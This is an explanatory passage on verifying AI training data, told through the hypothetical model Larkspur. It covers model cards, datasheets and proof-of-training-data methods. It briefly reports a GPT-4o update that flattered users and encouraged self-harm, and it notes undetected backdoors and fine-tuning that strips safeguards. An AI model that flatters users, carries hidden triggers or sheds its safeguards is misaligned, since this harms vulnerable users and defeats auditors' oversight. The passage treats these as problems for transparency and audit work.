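The novelist's full goal is that any author can find out within an hour, at no cost, whether Larkspur's training data included a copy of a particular book. The author would search for 20 passages of 50 words each, using a service that an independent auditor has compared with the data the company used. The passages should be rarely quoted, since a famous line could have come from a review.

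If the data contain the whole novel, the search will find it. If they contain only a 5% excerpt, each random passage has a 95% chance of falling outside it, so the chance that all 20 miss is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The novelist should search for the whole text if the service allows it. She still wouldn't know whether the model that wrote the synthetic conversations had been trained on her book. Trying to extract the novel from Larkspur's weights would settle the question only if it succeeded.

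**The developer.** The ten tests and the 2-point margin replace the vague "substantially equivalent" in the Open Source AI Definition. The cost is easy to estimate. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token:

6 × 7 billion × 3 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10²³

A modern GPU that sustains 400 trillion calculations a second would need about 87,500 hours to train the new model, so 256 of them would take about two weeks. The developer still wouldn't know whether the new model had the same faults as Larkspur outside the ten tests, or whether the published files had produced the published weights.

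**The tester.** Searching the data would reveal which questions had leaked word for word, and a language model could help to find reworded ones, with some false matches. The tester can also learn something without any data by writing new questions after Larkspur's release. Suppose the model gets 80% of 500 old questions right and 74% of 500 new ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 500 + 0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.027

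so the true gap is probably between 1 and 11 points. That suggests a leak, but the new questions may simply be harder. Even with all the data, the tester wouldn't know exactly what Larkspur would have scored without the leaked questions, short of retraining it.

With the checkpoints, the researcher can measure how often Larkspur gives in to users before and after each stage, then repeat the stage that made it give in more often, with some examples removed or their labels swapped. Blank, Ying and colleagues did this with Olmo, and they also needed the names of the models that had written the answers. The researcher would learn what to change in the training data but might still not know what happens inside the network when it gives in.

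A safety auditor can do most of the audit with the weights alone, including fine-tuning the model. If 3,000 prompts drawn at random from the defined set produce no harmful answers, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful answers for that set is below about 0.1%. With the company's own prompts and raw answers, the auditor could also check the company's published results. None of this rules out a backdoor whose trigger nobody tried, or a kind of harm that the set does not cover.

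The company could meet the auditor's goal without doing anything for the novelist, and it could build the novelist's search service without releasing any weights.

### Datasheets and model cards

Developers already have standard forms for much of this information. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They worried that a fault in a dataset can spread through a whole system, as a fault in a capacitor can. They cite three commercial programs that classified gender in photographs almost perfectly for lighter-skinned men but had error rates of up to 33% for darker-skinned women.

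A datasheet has seven groups of questions, covering why the dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected, how it was cleaned and labelled, what it is suitable for, how it is distributed and who maintains it. Specific questions include how much crowdworkers earned, whether people in the data consented and could withdraw their consent, and whether anyone could identify individuals by combining the data with other sources. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They also oppose filling in the form automatically, because they want dataset creators to reconsider their choices as they write.

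A good datasheet for Larkspur would help the novelist by naming the book collections the company used, and might help the researcher by describing how the company generated the conversations. The datasheet would not answer the sixth question of a transparency goal. Gebru and colleagues say they do not intend datasheets as proof of what a dataset contains.

A model card covers the finished model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a document of one or two pages with nine sections:

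- model details, such as the developer, version and licence
- intended use, including uses to avoid
- factors that may affect performance, such as a person's age or the type of camera
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The most distinctive requirement is to report results separately for groups of people and for combinations of groups, such as older women, because a good average can hide a high error rate for some groups.

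The section on training data is much less demanding. According to the template, this information "may not be possible to provide in practice", and a developer may give only minimal details. The card was also not meant to force companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. Larkspur's card could therefore follow the original proposal and still be useless to the novelist. It might not serve the safety auditor well either. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that model cards have no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and that datasheets do not cover the conditions under which a model is tested.

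### How completely developers fill them in

Model cards have become much more common. In October 2022, 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face had one (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024, *What's documented in AI?*). The paper reports this share as 44.2%, but its counts give 42.8%. By 2025, the share had risen to 67% of 1.86 million models (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*). Among the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026, 498 had a card (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*).

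The content of the cards has improved much less, if at all. In 2022, 17.4% of cards had a section on limitations. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran a program over 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. It found technical limitations for 16.7% of them, a safety-risk assessment for 9.8% and the name of at least one dataset for 39.4%. The two studies used different samples and methods, so the figures for limitations do not show an exact trend, but they give no sign of a large improvement.

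Some of the 2026 figures reflect the program more than the models. The program found no statement of intended use for any model, which can't be right. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found that about 60% of 100 model cards covered uses to avoid, and counted 97 different headings for information about use. A program that looks for particular fields will miss much of what people have written under other headings. The figures from Erfan and colleagues are therefore best read as a measure of how much information a computer can reliably find.

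Estimates of how often safety information appears vary for similar reasons. Chae and colleagues found safety-specific fields for 75.2% of the most popular models, and Mamirov and colleagues found safety evaluations in about 65% of the cards they examined, though these were often superficial. Many cards contain only a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" and don't describe any test that an auditor could repeat. Within the top 500, more popular models were no better documented than less popular ones.

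Information about training data may have become scarcer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that the share of models disclosing anything about their training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Datasets are also poorly documented. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined datasets from four repositories and found that very few included more than half of the recommended information.

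Lack of time does not seem to be the main reason. When Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, each card took about 40 minutes. But an outsider can only write down what is already public. The facts that the novelist and the researcher need, such as where the books came from and which model wrote the conversations, have to come from the developer. These facts also get lost as people adapt models. Laufer and colleagues found that cards become shorter and more standardised from one generation of fine-tuned models to the next, although each generation has a longer history to describe.

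### Checking what a developer discloses

A document helps only if people have reason to believe it. Three techniques can provide evidence about training data, and some are much more mature than others.

| Technique | What it can establish | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Searchable index | Whether a text is in the data that the developer disclosed | In public use on trillions of tokens |
| Cryptographic commitment | That the developer has not changed a dataset since a certain date | Well-established cryptography |
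| Proof of training data | That a certain dataset produced these weights | Research prototypes, with the cheapest tested up to 2 billion parameters |

OLMoTrace shows that the first technique works at full scale. A company that keeps its data private can also use an index to provide membership access, but people outside the company could not tell whether it had left some documents out.

A company can make later changes to its dataset detectable by publishing a hash of the dataset before training, which is called a commitment. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and finding a second file with the same string is practically impossible. If a court or an auditor later gets to see the data, they can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody has altered the file. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025)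 favours committing before training because this binds the developer in advance.

The hash does not show that the company trained on that file. It also cannot help the novelist search for her book, because her copy would have a different hash even if only the line breaks differed. She still needs an index, and the auditor can use the commitment to check that the index covers the right data.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any method that convinces someone else which data produced a set of weights. One of their techniques uses the fact that models briefly predict a text unusually well just after training on it. A verifier with the checkpoints can check for this effect at the points in training when the developer says each text was used. But even if every declared text shows the effect,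 the developer could still have added undeclared ones.

Zero-knowledge proofs offer much stronger evidence. They let someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to the data and weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and later answers auditors' questions about them. But these proofs are slow to produce. One leading method takes a little under a second per training step for a model with 10 million parameters. Larkspur is 700 times larger, so if the time grew in proportion, proving a run of 750,000 steps could take about 17 years.

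Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, avoid most of this cost by checking only some of the steps. Their system works as follows:

1. At every step, it records short fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer's state and the batch of training data.
2. It links each record to the one before, so that nobody can remove or replace a record without breaking the chain.
3. It picks steps at random, runs them again and compares the results with the records.

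The system fingerprints the weights by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix, which is quick. A change that leaves the fingerprint intact has to affect many weights, so it is easier to detect by repeating a step. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. At that rate, the developer's two-week run would take up to 17 days.

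The random checks are good at catching large-scale cheating. If the system repeats 1% of steps and relies on nothing else, the chance that 500 dishonest steps all go undetected is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. For ten dishonest steps, the chance is about 90%. A verifier worried about a few poisoned documents would therefore need to repeat far more steps.

The certificate can also show that a given text was not in the training data, even if the data stay secret. Larkspur's tester could use this to rule out word-for-word leaks without the company publishing anything else, but it wouldn't detect reworded questions. The practical version depends on a small hidden program that runs on the trainer's computers. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy or forge this program, though a company with enough at stake might well try.

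Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the model generates much of its own training data as it trains. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the protocol by Choi and colleagues requires all the data to be known in advance. Recording each batch during training could in principle avoid this problem.

No technique of this kind can confirm that an author gave consent or that data workers received the pay a datasheet describes. Shen and colleagues expect checking these claims to depend on complaints from people who know the facts, such as the workers.

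### Privacy, misuse and access for vetted researchers

Full disclosure can harm people who had no say in it. If Larkspur's data include medical records or private addresses, publishing the data exposes those people again, and deleting the file later won't remove copies that others have made. A datasheet can reveal this problem before release if the company answers its privacy questions honestly.

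Published weights are just as hard to recall. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models. When outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Users can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards by fine-tuning it.

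*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a 2026 paper by Tse, Galeev and colleagues at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, weighs these dangers against the benefits of outside scrutiny, cheaper research and less dependence on a few companies. It recommends judging each release of a very capable open model separately, and more cautiously than a closed one, because the developer can't monitor or withdraw an open model once it is released.

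Stating a goal precisely often reduces the conflict between transparency and safety, because many goals don't require publishing dangerous material. A company that removes texts on making pathogens from its training data should not publish them as a collection, but an auditor mainly needs to know how the filter worked and how much it removed. Developers could easily disclose the amount removed, yet Casper and colleagues find that model cards often omit it. That omission makes it hard to explain why filtering has greatly reduced some models' knowledge of dangerous biology but had little effect in an experiment on gpt-oss.

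If a goal requires sensitive data, the company can give access to vetted researchers instead of the public. Shen and colleagues connect partial access to the EU's Digital Services Act, under which approved researchers can request data from very large online platforms. For Larkspur, an independent body could check researchers' qualifications and plans, then let them search the full dataset on secure computers and take away counts and test results, but no documents. The company could also give these researchers the weights before anyone else. Casper and colleagues recommend this kind of staged release because a developer can still change its plans if early users find a problem.

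This would suit the tester, the researcher and the safety auditor, if the secure computers are powerful enough for their experiments. The novelist could ask for a search on her behalf. It would not help the developer who wants to rebuild Larkspur, because that requires a copy of the data. A company worried about trade secrets might see that limit as an advantage.

The main weakness is that everyone else has to trust a small group. If the company chooses the researchers, it can favour friendly ones, and if it can veto their papers, the public may hear only good news. An independent body should therefore control both decisions. The company could also show the researchers a cleaned copy of the data, with the pirated books removed. The researchers could detect this by comparing the copy's hash with one published before training, but only if the company had published one and could prove that it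 trained on the same file.
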